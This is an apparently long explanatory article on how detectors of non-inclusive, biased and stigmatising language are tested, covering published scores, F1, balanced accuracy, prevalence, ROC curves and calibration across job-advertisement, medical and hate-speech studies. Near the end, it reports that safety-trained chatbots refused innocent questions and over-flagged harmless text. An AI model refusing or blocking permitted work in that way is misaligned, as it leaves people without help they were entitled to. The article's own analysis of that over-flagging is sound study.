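The published scores are detailed enough to check this. Accuracy is an average of recall and specificity, weighted by the share of texts in each class. If *s* is the share of positive texts, then for untuned Phi-3:

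0.553 = *s* × 1.000 + (1 − *s*) × 0.023, so *s* = 0.54

The scores of six of the seven models are consistent, to three decimal places, with a real test set of 94 texts, 51 positive and 43 negative. Mistral's scores fit 88 texts instead, as if six of its answers had been left out of the count. The scores don't show whether "positive" means inclusive or non-inclusive.

The synthetic test set, which the researchers generated from templates, helps settle which label counts as positive. The same calculation gives about 70% positive texts, and the published scores imply that the seven models together gave the positive answer about three times in four. Mohammadi and colleagues report that "inclusive" answers were twice as common as "non-inclusive" ones on this set. The proportions differ a little, but if positive meant non-inclusive, "inclusive" would have been the rarer answer. So positive very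 probably means inclusive, as the paper states.

The two readings put the errors on different people:

| Untuned Phi-3, 94 real texts | If positive means inclusive | If positive means non-inclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Non-inclusive texts flagged | 1 of 43 | 51 of 51 |
| Inclusive texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 51 | 42 of 43 |
| Main error | Misses | False flags |
| Who bears it | Job seekers whom the wording puts off | Writers who get needless warnings |

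An employer who took "recall 1.000" to mean that this model catches every biased advertisement might buy it and accept some false alarms. The model would actually approve almost every advertisement, including one for an "infermiere" (the masculine form of "nurse" in Italian).

Mohammadi and colleagues also describe high recall as a notable strength of almost all the models. They define recall as the share of inclusive texts that a model correctly leaves unflagged, which for a detector is usually called specificity. Leaving Phi-3 aside, Llama 3 flagged only 3 of the 43 non-inclusive texts and Qwen 2 flagged 7. The models' high recall therefore came largely from answering "inclusive" to nearly everything.

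### Generated text and real text

Labelled job advertisements are scarce, especially in languages other than English, so Mohammadi and colleagues generated most of their data. They split real advertisements into sentences, replaced job titles, adjectives and verbs with gaps, and filled the gaps from a list of words marked as masculine, feminine or neutral. A text with a masculine or feminine word got the label "non-inclusive", and a text with only neutral words got "inclusive". This produced thousands of labelled examples without anyone having to read them.

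They fine-tuned Phi-3 on 5,712 of these examples. They split the sentence templates into training and test sets before filling the gaps, so the model wasn't tested on sentences it had trained on. They don't mention splitting the word list, so the tuned model may already have seen many of the test words in training, along with the rule that produced the labels.

On generated text, the tuned model had a recall of 0.990 and a specificity of 0.992. On real text, these fell to 0.824 and 0.581. Inclusive text is the positive class here, so specificity is the share of non-inclusive texts that the model caught. It missed fewer than 1 in 100 non-inclusive texts in the generated set but 18 of 43 in the real one.

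Training on templates can't be the only reason the tuned model did worse on real advertisements, because GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model without that training, did worse on them too. Its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, fell from 0.888 to 0.647, while the tuned model's fell from 0.991 to 0.702. Real sentences can mention people in ways that templates don't cover, and deciding whether a sentence excludes anybody may take more than checking a word's gender.

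The tuned model still had the highest balanced accuracy on real text, so generated data can be useful for training. It is much less useful for testing, because a developer who had only the generated test set would have expected the tool to miss almost nothing.

Real text can be unrepresentative too. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025), a community project, included a test in which models had to mark the gendered words in a sentence. It reports that one model marked unrelated words in 38% of cases on administrative text, but in under 3% on more generic sentences. A city council that relied on the second figure would underestimate how many corrections its staff would have to dismiss.

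Landi and colleagues trained a detector on maternity records to find biased language in medical notes. They found that many of its errors came from psychiatric notes, which have their own conventions. For example, "appropriately dressed" is a routine observation in a mental state examination, though it could read as a judgement of the patient elsewhere.

Testing a detector on sentences from style guides can also hide how it performs on ordinary text. In *Exploring Techniques to Detect and Mitigate Non-Inclusive Language Bias in Marketing Communications*, Chakravarthi, Kumaresan and colleagues (2023) built a word list from the guidelines of governments and other organisations, and took their 788 test comments from websites of the same kind. Guidelines usually give clear examples in which the offending word is easy to spot, but in marketing copy it may be less obvious. The test therefore measured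 how well one set of guidelines covered the examples in others, and gave little evidence of how the list would perform on actual marketing.

### What F1 leaves out

F1 combines precision and recall, so it seems to guard against a detector that flags everything. It does so only when the target wording is rare. If a share *p* of the texts is positive, a program that always gives the positive answer has a recall of 1 and a precision of *p*, and its score is:

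F1 = 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*)

A program that labels every text positive gets an F1 score of 0.18 when 10% of the texts are positive, 0.67 when 50% are, and 0.82 when 70% are. On the generated job advertisements, a program that always answered "inclusive" would have scored 0.825, slightly above untuned Phi-3's 0.818.

The results on the real advertisements show how this affects a ranking. The table below converts the published scores into counts. It omits Mistral, whose scores correspond to a different number of texts than the others. The last row shows a hypothetical program that never flags anything.

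| Model, on 94 real texts | Non-inclusive texts flagged (of 43) | Inclusive texts wrongly flagged (of 51) | F1, inclusive as positive (published) | F1, non-inclusive as positive | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, tuned | 25 | 9 | 0.757 | 0.649 | 0.702 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32 | 23 | 0.622 | 0.653 | 0.647 |
| Gemma 2 | 14 | 12 | 0.655 | 0.406 | 0.545 |
| Qwen 2 | 7 | 4 | 0.701 | 0.259 | 0.542 |
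| Llama 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.709 | 0.128 | 0.525 |
| Phi-3, untuned | 1 | 0 | 0.708 | 0.045 | 0.512 |
| Always "inclusive" | 0 | 0 | 0.703 | 0 | 0.500 |

GPT-4o-mini had the lowest published F1 of the models, and a program that never flags anything would have scored higher than three of them. When F1 is recalculated from the same answers with non-inclusive text as the positive class, GPT-4o-mini matches the tuned model and untuned Phi-3 falls from 0.708 to 0.045.

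This happens because F1 ignores true negatives, which here are the non-inclusive texts that a model correctly flagged. Flagging those texts is the tool's purpose, but F1 gives no direct credit for it.

Balanced accuracy counts both classes:

Balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) ÷ 2

Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of each class that a program labels correctly, so swapping the classes doesn't change it. A program that gives every text the same answer scores exactly 0.5, however common the target wording is. Mohammadi and colleagues published balanced accuracy and specificity as well as F1, so readers can work out what happened.

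Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the measure for choosing automated judges, the classifiers that AI developers use to count how often a language model misbehaves. Most of the researchers work at Meta. Their main argument concerns counting, and it applies just as well to a labour authority that wants to know whether non-inclusive advertisements are becoming rarer. A detector flags some of the non-inclusive advertisements and some of the others:

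measured share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

If the true share changes, the measured share changes by that amount multiplied by (recall − false positive rate). This multiplier, called Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. For the tuned Phi-3 on real text it is about 0.4, so if the true share fell by 20 percentage points, the authority would measure a fall of about 8. With untuned Phi-3 it would measure a fall of about half a point and might conclude that nothing had improved.

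Balanced accuracy is a weaker guide when someone has to act on each flag. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 language model responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. Judge A found 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 other responses, while Judge B found 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B scores slightly higher on F1 (0.47 against 0.45), but A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75), and they call A the better judge.

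They are right if the goal is to measure how common violations are. But A found 16 more violations and raised 64 more false flags, or four for each extra violation. A labour inspector looking for illegal advertisements might accept that, but people using a writing tool might switch it off. With 83 violations and 917 harmless responses, one miss lowers balanced accuracy as much as about 11 false flags do. Collot and colleagues advise looking at the underlying counts as well.

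Averages across classes can also hide a failure on the class the detector is meant to find. Ubani, Nielsen and Li (2023), in *Detecting Exclusive Language During Pair Programming*, fine-tuned BERT on conversations between students writing code in pairs. They labelled an utterance "exclusive" if it showed that one partner had been left out of some part of the work. Only 686 of the 40,490 utterances were exclusive. The model's weighted average F1 was 0.91, but its F1 on exclusive utterances was about 0.45.

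A weighted average counts each class in proportion to its size, and exclusive utterances made up 1.7% of the total. A model that found none of them would have scored only about 0.01 lower. The human annotators also found this class difficult, with an F1 of 0.58 when measured against each other, so the model's 0.45 is less poor than it looks. But a teacher who wanted to know which students were being left out would learn little from the weighted average of 0.91. The marketing word list's best F1 also depended on the average used, at 0.62 when weighted by class size and 0.39 when each class counted equally.

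### Asking the same question again

Unlike a word list, a prompted model may give different answers to the same request. Jacas and colleagues gave each chatbot the same request three times in a row. GPT-4 found 35 of the 64 terms on its first attempt, 28 on its second and 24 on its third, so its recall fell from 55% to 38%. Its first result was close behind that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its third was nearer to BART's.

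Chance may not fully explain the fall. Jacas and colleagues used the ordinary chat websites, where a model's earlier answers can affect its later ones in the same conversation. If they made all three requests in one conversation, GPT-4 may have given shorter answers later because it had already provided the details. Starting a new conversation for each request would rule this out.

Chatbots normally choose each word partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to pick the better of two answers to a question, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from that question's majority verdict. About three in ten questions got the same verdict every time, but for a similar number, more than 20% of the verdicts differed from the majority.

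Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were similar in quality and shuffled the order within each pair, which can itself affect the verdict. Flagging "blacklist" is an easier task, and its verdicts are probably more stable. Verdicts are most likely to change on borderline texts, which are also the ones people in this field argue about. Setting the temperature to zero made the verdicts steadier but not fully consistent. For these questions, a majority vote needed 11 runs, on average, to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time.

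A detector's reasons can vary more between runs than its verdicts do. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) describes five identical runs on each of 70 prompts. One system changed its label on 11 prompts and the passage it cited on 23. An inspector who checks a flag against the cited passage could therefore see different evidence from one run to the next.

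Getting the same answer on every run doesn't prove that a model is reliable, either. Hu's models almost always repeated their verdicts because Hu had them pick the most probable answer each time. They answered by choosing option A (flag) or option B (do not flag), and Hu retested four of them on three benchmarks with the letters swapped. In 4 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the errors changed from mostly flagging harmless text to mostly missing harmful text, or the other way round. Rewording the instructions caused such a reversal in only one combination.

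### What a test report should contain

A useful test report states which answer is treated as positive and gives all four counts: correct flags, false flags, misses and correct passes. Readers can then calculate measures the researchers left out. The report should also say what happened to unusable answers, because dropping them favours a model that often fails to answer.

A test report should describe the harmless texts and give separate results for hard negatives, the harmless texts most easily mistaken for biased ones. Mohammadi and colleagues labelled a heading such as "Descrizione del ruolo:" (role description) as inclusive, although it mentions no person. The *Inclusively Classification Model*, an Italian classifier on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, avoids this by using three classes, which separate inclusive sentences from those that are "not pertinent", such as "La scuola è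 chiusa" (the school is closed). Without a division like this, a developer can raise specificity by adding more headings to the test.

The test texts should come from the place where the tool will be used, and the report should state how common the target wording is there. Researchers may want a test set with roughly equal numbers of texts with and without that wording, since a sample of 1,000 ordinary advertisements might contain only a handful of discriminatory ones. Recall and specificity measured on such a set are still meaningful if the texts within each class are typical. But researchers have to recalculate precision for the real prevalence, and the result is usually lower.

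A test report on a prompted model should give the exact model version, the date, the full prompt, the temperature and the number of runs. It should also give the range of results across runs and the share of texts whose label changed, because an average alone could hide a borderline text that the model flags in half the runs.

Small tests also need confidence intervals, which show how far a score might be from the result of a much larger test. The tuned Phi-3 flagged 25 of 43 non-inclusive texts, or 58%, with a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 72%. GPT-4o-mini flagged 32, or 74%, with an interval of 60% to 85%. Both intervals use the Wilson method, which suits small samples. They overlap, so these 43 texts leave some doubt about which model would catch more.

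*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formula for confidence intervals, which relies on the central limit theorem, is unreliable on small test sets and does not apply to F-scores. It found that bootstrap intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the test items, also performed poorly. Both methods would fail on a test of NISCAN, the scanner for computer code, in which Tan and colleagues checked 62 of its flags on top-priority terms in identifiers and found them all correct. The usual formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, as if no error were possible, and so would the simplest kind of bootstrap, because every resample would also be perfect. Tan and colleagues used the Wilson method, which gave 94.2% to 100%.

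Finally, a report should give results for each group the text describes and, where known, for each group of writers. Hu's study gives no results by group or dialect. Wang and Song (2026) show in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* what an overall score can hide. In September 2026, they gave four current models 3,728 short English texts from HateCheck, a hate speech detection test that includes harmless texts that resemble hate speech. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 0.95.

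HateCheck repeats 421 of its sentences for seven groups, changing only the group's name. Hy4 Preview, a Chinese model, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the difference was 4.4 points. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap.

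These sentences are openly hostile, so the figures are weak evidence of how the same models would handle job advertisements. The method could easily be adapted, though. A tester could write an advertisement asking for a male receptionist, change "male" to "female", and check whether the detector flags both versions.

Using the same sentence for every group also keeps a test from overstating a detector's bias. Another of the models, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless texts about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On matched sentences, the difference shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Of its 13 false flags on texts about Black people, 8 were on reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without contempt. HateCheck includes such texts for only some groups, so a report should list them separately and leave them out of comparisons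 between groups.

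## Why does catching nearly everything often mean flagging harmless text?

A detector with very high recall may have learned to recognise non-inclusive wording and have a low threshold for flagging it, or it may have learned almost nothing and flag nearly every passage. Both kinds of detector produce many false flags. An operator can easily reduce them in the first kind by raising the threshold and accepting a few more misses. Raising the threshold doesn't help with the second kind, because it scores harmless passages as high as non-inclusive ones.

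### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows which kind of detector an operator has. It plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Suppose a detector gives five non-inclusive sentences scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and five harmless ones scores of 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

| Flag every score above | Recall | False positive rate |
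|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |

Each row is one point on the curve. This detector works fairly well, but one non-inclusive sentence scores only 0.30. To catch it, the operator also has to flag the harmless sentences at 0.40 and 0.70. High recall usually means flagging some harmless text, because the last few target passages are the ones that look most like it. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.88 here, because the detector scores the non-inclusive sentence above the harmless one in 22 of the 25 possible pairs.

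If a detector guesses at random, the curve is a diagonal line because recall always equals the false positive rate. To catch 95% of the target passages, the detector would also have to flag 95% of the harmless ones.

A model that answers only yes or no gives a single point instead of a curve. The gap between its recall and its false positive rate still shows whether it can tell the two kinds of text apart. A model that always answers yes has a recall and a false positive rate of 100%, so it falls on the diagonal, like a model that guesses at random.

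### Two kinds of detector on the same medical teaching material

*AI-Powered Detection of Inappropriate Language in Medical School Curricula* (Salavati, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors of both kinds using about 500 syllabi, slide sets and readings from the University of Washington School of Medicine, more than 12,000 pages in total. Trained annotators, supervised by a medical expert, had marked more than 4,000 excerpts for bias or for inappropriate language about social identities. Of these, 1,618 contained at least one of the six most common kinds of inappropriate language.

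Several of the rules depend on context. The annotators objected to "women" in a statistic about polycystic ovary syndrome because they wanted sex terms for populations, and to "78y/o female" in a case report because they wanted gender terms for individuals. The other categories cover vague age terms ("older adults"), pairs that leave out non-binary people ("a woman or man"), labels that reduce people to a condition ("diabetics") and outdated terms ("mental retardation"). Where annotators had marked overlapping excerpts, the researchers kept the longest one and gave it every label any annotator had assigned. One annotator's objection was therefore enough to add a label that a majority vote would have discarded.

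The harmless excerpts were hard negatives of two kinds. Experts had reviewed the first kind and found no inappropriate language, although many raised other concerns. For example, "psychomotor retardation" is a correct clinical term, and "alcoholic hepatitis" is the name of a disease. Another excerpt lists a mother going to work among events that can disturb a child's growth. The annotators thought it reinforced a stereotype, but its wording broke none of the six rules.

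The researchers extracted the second set from the same documents by searching for words about sex, age and other identities. They presumed these excerpts were appropriate because none carried a flag. Some of the labels are debatable. One excerpt mentions "cancer patients", which someone who applies the person-first rule strictly might change to "patients with cancer".

Salavati and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT and BioBERT, two small language models from around 2019, and tested them on excerpts held back from training. They also prompted four larger models from 2024 with definitions and worked examples. The multilabel detector in the table is a version of DistilBERT that predicts all six categories at once.

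| Detector | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, reviewed negatives only | 0.473 | 0.792 | 0.870 |
| DistilBERT, both sets of negatives | 0.652 | 0.846 | 0.943 |
| BioBERT, both sets | 0.568 | 0.898 | 0.940 |
| Multilabel DistilBERT, both sets | 0.786 | 0.670 | 0.941 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.179 | 1.000 | 0.523 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.179 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| MedLlama3 8B, prompted | 0.163 | 0.991 | 0.491 |
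| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.156 | 0.801 | 0.550 |

The two general Llama models appear to have flagged nearly every excerpt. If so, their precision is close to the share of test excerpts that were inappropriate, which would be about 18%. The 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one. GPT-4o missed a fifth of the inappropriate excerpts and still had the lowest precision.

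The best DistilBERT detector missed about 15% of the inappropriate excerpts, and about a third of its flags were false. If 18% of its test excerpts were inappropriate, it flagged only about one harmless excerpt in ten. The multilabel version has almost the same AUC, meaning it ranks excerpts about equally well, but it has lower recall and higher precision. The two differ mainly in how readily they flag an excerpt, much as one detector would at two different thresholds.

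Adding the extracted negatives, which are harmless excerpts, to DistilBERT's training data raised its precision from 0.473 to 0.652 and also raised its recall. The detector must have learned something from these examples. Salavati and colleagues don't make clear whether they also added the excerpts to the test set, but doing so could not have raised precision, because extra harmless text in a test can only add false flags.

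The benefit varied between categories. These are the results for six separate DistilBERT detectors, one per category, before and after the researchers added the extracted negatives:

| Category | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gender terms | 0.454 → 0.759 | 0.863 → 0.876 |
| Sex terms | 0.452 → 0.837 | 0.897 → 0.904 |
| Age terms | 0.236 → 0.379 | 0.747 → 0.639 |
| Exclusive pairs | 0.660 → 0.663 | 0.742 → 0.852 |
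| Labels for patients | 0.635 → 0.849 | 0.968 → 0.893 |
| Outdated terms | 0.404 → 0.602 | 0.802 → 0.775 |

For sex terms, precision almost doubled and recall barely changed. About three in five flags on age terms were still false. Medical text mentions age constantly, and the rule allows "childhood" but not "older adults".

### The same model with and without examples

A prompted model's recall can change drastically even when the model stays the same. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026) used 3,643 notes about hospital patients. Human annotators had classed 1,783 of them as stigmatising. A typical stigmatising sentence, paraphrased, was "The patient refused to cooperate again despite multiple reminders." A harmless one said that the patient had declined a procedure after discussing its risks and benefits.

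The researchers gave the notes to two Llama models from 2024, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and asked for a single letter, S for stigmatising or N for not. Half of the runs included six examples in the prompt, three of each kind. The researchers also tried three values for temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are.

Without examples, at the lowest temperature, the 8B model flagged 15.2% of the stigmatising notes and 1.7% of the harmless ones. With examples, it flagged 94.1% and 52.6%. The 3B model without examples flagged only 2.0% of the stigmatising notes and 0.3% of the harmless ones. Temperature mattered much less. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.75 reduced the share of stigmatising notes that the 8B model flagged with examples by about three percentage points.

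The examples raised the 8B model's recall by more than random extra flagging would have. If someone took its answers without examples and flagged further notes at random until 52.6% of the harmless ones were flagged, recall would be about 59%, compared with the 94.1% the model reached. But the model may have been able to rank the notes this well all along, with the examples only lowering its threshold for flagging. Scores for each note would have shown whether this was the case, but the model gave only single-letter answers, which Xavier and colleagues acknowledge kept them from drawing a ROC curve.

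### Why most flags are false when the wording is rare

In this sample, 63% of the 8B model's flags were correct (1,677 of 2,656). That figure depends on the sample, in which almost half of the notes were stigmatising. Suppose that a hospital runs the same model on 10,000 notes and that 5% of them are stigmatising:

- Of the 500 stigmatising notes, the model flags 94.1%, or about 470.
- Of the 9,500 harmless notes, it flags 52.6%, or about 5,000.
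- Precision is 470 ÷ 5,470, or about 9%.

The model's error rates are the same as before, but there are now 19 harmless notes for every stigmatising one. In general, if *p* is the prevalence:

precision = recall × *p* ÷ (recall × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*))

The same calculation for other settings in the study gives these results:

| Setting | Precision in the study | Correct flags per 10,000 notes | False flags per 10,000 notes | Precision at 5% prevalence |
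|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B with examples | 63% | 470 | 5,000 | 9% |
| 3B with examples, temperature 0.75 | 80% | 191 | 858 | 18% |
| 8B without examples | 90% | 76 | 158 | 32% |
| 3B without examples | 85% | 10 | 31 | 24% |

Every setting loses most of its precision. At this prevalence, a model with a recall of 94.1% would need a specificity of about 95% for half of its flags to be correct.

Prevalence can also make one kind of document look harder than another. Xavier and colleagues report an accuracy of 69.4% on emergency department notes and 55.8% on plans of care, averaged over all their Llama settings. They suggest that structure and language explain the gap, but prevalence seems to be a simpler explanation. Recall was similar for the emergency notes and the plans (39% and 35%), as was specificity (84% and 87%), but 60% of the plans were stigmatising, against 33% of the emergency notes.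 Because the models missed most stigmatising documents of both kinds, accuracy was lower for the plans, which were more often stigmatising.

The share of real clinical notes that contain stigmatising language varies widely with the definition and the kind of note. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025) cites a study that found such language in 43% to 59% of admission notes, consultation notes and discharge summaries. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* (Sethi, Caskey and colleagues, 2026) looked only for stigmatising terms about substance use and found them in 2,072 of 288,130 intensive care notes from the University of Wisconsin, or 0.72%.

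Sethi and colleagues tested a 2024 detector, a fine-tuned 8B Llama 3, on the full set and on a balanced sample with equal numbers of stigmatising and harmless notes. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was 0.978 on the balanced sample and 0.759 on the full set. If its error rates were the same on both, these scores imply a recall of about 97% and a false positive rate of just over 1%. Those rates are excellent by the standards of the field, but on the full set they would produce roughly 2,000 correct flags and 3,600 false ones, so nearly two-thirds of the flags would be wrong.

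Some of those flags may count as false only because of how the text was labelled. An addiction specialist reviewed 93 false flags that the same model had raised on notes from another hospital, and judged that 10 were stigmatising language the original labelling had missed. Definitions also differ between studies. Sethi and colleagues count "alcoholic cirrhosis" among the most frequent stigmatising terms, while Salavati and colleagues use an excerpt about "alcoholic liver cirrhosis" as a harmless example. A detector that had learned the first study's definition perfectly would therefore still raise false flags when tested against the second study's labels.

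### When many false flags are worth accepting

Salavati and colleagues wanted high recall and were willing to accept some false flags, since an expert would check each one before anybody changed the teaching material. Whether that is sensible depends on what each error costs. Suppose that a passage has probability *p* of containing the target wording, that a miss costs *M* and that a false flag costs *F*. Leaving the passage alone costs *p* × *M* on average, and flagging it costs (1 − *p*) × *F*. Flagging is therefore cheaper when:

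*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.1. An operator who follows the rule is right to flag a passage that is 89% likely to be harmless. If the detector deletes posts without review and a wrongful deletion is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 0.9.

The same reasoning can help a hospital choose between the 8B model with and without examples. At 5% prevalence, adding examples prevents about 394 misses per 10,000 notes but creates about 4,840 more false flags, so the examples are worth using only if a miss does more than about 12 times as much harm as a false flag. On the study's own sample, they prevented 1,406 misses and added 948 false flags, so they would be worth using even if a miss did slightly less harm than a false flag. A hospital that relied on the published accuracy could therefore choose the wrong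 setting for its own notes.

The threshold rule works only with calibrated scores. A score is calibrated if, among all passages that score 0.1, one in ten contains the target wording. Training on a balanced sample breaks this when the wording is rare in practice, because the model learns to expect it in every second passage. An operator who knows the real prevalence can correct the score by working with odds, which are the probability divided by one minus the probability:

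corrected odds = odds from the score × odds of the real prevalence ÷ odds of the training prevalence

A detector trained on balanced data might give a note a score of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1 that the note is stigmatising. If only 0.72% of real notes are stigmatising, the corrected probability is about 12%. Without this correction, the operator would treat a flag that is probably false as almost certainly correct.

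The rule is harder to apply to prompted models. In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tried three ways to get a confidence score from Llama 2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo when the models judged implicit hate speech, which expresses hostility without openly hateful words. They asked each model for a percentage, counted how often its answers agreed across several versions of the prompt, and read the probability it gave to each answer word.

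All three methods produced scores in a narrow range that hardly changed with the difficulty of the text. On the hardest of three data sets, a wrong answer had between a 50% and 67% chance of showing more uncertainty than a right one, where 50% is no better than guessing. On the easiest, the best combination reached 96%. Confidence was therefore least informative on difficult text, where an operator would most want it. These models are old, and newer ones may be better calibrated.

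### Why some models say yes too often

The prompt may have caused much of the over-flagging in the medical teaching study. In the version printed in their appendix, Salavati and colleagues ask the model to look for anything that "might signal" inappropriate language. They then give six examples, the harmless excerpts about psychomotor retardation, alcoholic hepatitis and so on. They explain each example, in several cases describing the wording as acceptable, but they give all six the label 1, which means inappropriate.

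If the models received the six examples in this form, each one taught them to answer yes. The labels may be a misprint, and the paper doesn't comment on them. Until someone repeats the test with corrected labels, the AUC values near 0.5 are weak evidence that prompted models can't do this task.

Other results suggest that models can catch most stigmatising sentences without flagging most harmless ones. Chen and colleagues tested general models from 2024 on 5,043 sentences from hospital records. Every sentence contained a potentially stigmatising term such as "noncompliant", and 64% were stigmatising, so flagging them all would have given a precision of 0.64. The most effective prompt named the term and listed five signs of stigma, such as doubt about what a patient reports. With this prompt and no examples, Llama 3 8B had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.87, and Gemma 2 9B had 0.84 and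 0.88.

When Chen and colleagues asked Gemma only whether the text conveyed stigmatisation, its precision was 0.78 and its recall 0.72. The better prompt raised both, so it helped the model distinguish stigmatising sentences from harmless ones rather than just flag more text. Landi and colleagues also got better results by naming the keyword. A fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, still did better on Chen and colleagues' sentences, with a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.91 and an AUC of 0.973. However, it needed 3,543 labelled sentences for training.

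*Detecting HIV-Related Stigma in Clinical Narratives Using Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a narrow gap between the two approaches. In one comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, given a single example, was 84% accurate, compared with 79% for a fine-tuned BERT. These scores fit a test of only 38 items, where the gap would be two answers. MedGemma, Google's medical model, reached 77% without examples, but that score excludes the 32% of cases in which it gave no usable answer.

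Examples can also make a model flag less. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) asked three models whether edits broke Wikipedia's neutrality policy. Half of the edits were biased. GPT-3.5 labeled 83% of them all as biased without examples and 59% with ten examples from the same topic, but its accuracy only rose from about 54% to 56%. Those figures imply that recall fell from about 87% to 65% and the false positive rate from about 79% to 53%. The examples made GPT-3.5 flag fewer edits but barely improved its ability to distinguish biased edits from neutral ones, which stayed close to chance.

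In the Wikipedia study, models did best on biased edits with an obviously subjective word, such as "brilliant", but relying on such words also caused false flags. One neutral edit reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 flagged the edit for stating an opinion as fact, even though it attributed the word to the advertisement. *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (Kim and Lee, 2025) similarly describes language models as overly sensitive to toxic language and to mentions of vulnerable groups.

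Sethi and colleagues tested this more directly with notes that all contained a listed term. Some used it harmlessly, as in a "junky" cough or a patient's own description of feeling drunk. A keyword search's macro F1 fell from 0.68 on the full test to 0.34 on these notes. Llama 3 with written guidelines in the prompt fell from 0.89 to 0.69, and the fine-tuned version fell from 0.97 to 0.90. The prompted model apparently depended more on the listed words than the fine-tuned one did.

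But loaded words don't explain every false flag. Xavier and colleagues looked at some of the notes their models had wrongly flagged and found neutral descriptions of fractures, controlled diabetes and complications after surgery. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 2 and Mixtral flagged harmless statements that combined a group with a sensitive topic, such as a news headline about vandals who had targeted the home of Black women. For some rules, attention to individual words helps. On phrases like "both males and females", Salavati and colleagues' simplest detector, which used word-level features, had a higher AUC than any of the fine-tuned language models when all the negative examples used in training had been reviewed.

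**Class weighting.** Developers often give errors on the rarer class more weight in training so that the detector doesn't learn to ignore that class. Salavati and colleagues did this for most of their fine-tuned detectors, weighting each class in inverse proportion to its frequency. If 18% of the excerpts are inappropriate, a missed one then counts about 4.6 times as much as a false flag. With that weighting, a well-trained detector with a nominal threshold of 0.5 will flag any excerpt whose true probability of being inappropriate is above 18%.

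Consistent with this, the weighted DistilBERT had higher recall and lower precision than the unweighted multilabel version, while their AUCs were almost equal. The two also differed in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. Weighting can explain only a shift towards more flags, and only in detectors trained with it, so it doesn't apply to the prompted Llama models.

A long note gives a detector more chances to make a mistake. For their prompted models, Sethi and colleagues split notes into chunks of 1,000 tokens and flagged the whole note if the model flagged any chunk. If a model wrongly flags 5% of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 40% of harmless notes with ten chunks (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Xavier and colleagues found that false flags were most common in long, dense notes, though they didn't describe splitting them.

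Safety training, which teaches chatbots to refuse harmful requests, may also make them too quick to see harm. Earlier studies found that models refused innocent questions, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Zhang and colleagues built on those studies and found a similar pattern in Llama 2 and Mixtral, whose false flags outnumbered their misses on two of the three data sets. GPT-3.5 had slightly more misses than false flags.

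A general tendency to see harm doesn't fit the rest of the evidence well. GPT-3.5 over-flagged Wikipedia edits but not hate speech, and Mistral-Medium tended to call the same edits neutral. The 8B Llama flagged 8% of Xavier and colleagues' notes when given no examples and 73% when given some, although its safety training was the same in both runs. Safety training may still contribute. A proper test would run the same model on the same texts before and after that training, and none of these studies did.

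### Newer models and real posts

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these tests on real text, drew representative samples from all public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. Annotators labelled 540,000 of them, and across eight languages an average of only 0.29% were hateful.

The researchers tested Perspective API and widely used open classifiers, and found no threshold in any language that gave both high precision and high recall. They also prompted GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, with a definition of hate speech and an instruction not to count posts that were merely offensive. The model reached high recall only with very low precision.

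Yet the classifiers ranked tweets well. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In 100,000 tweets, that would put about 145 of the 290 hateful ones among the 3,200 highest-scoring tweets. Hateful tweets would be roughly 16 times as common there as in the whole collection, but they are so rare overall that if a detector flagged all 3,200, more than 95% of the flagged tweets would still be harmless.

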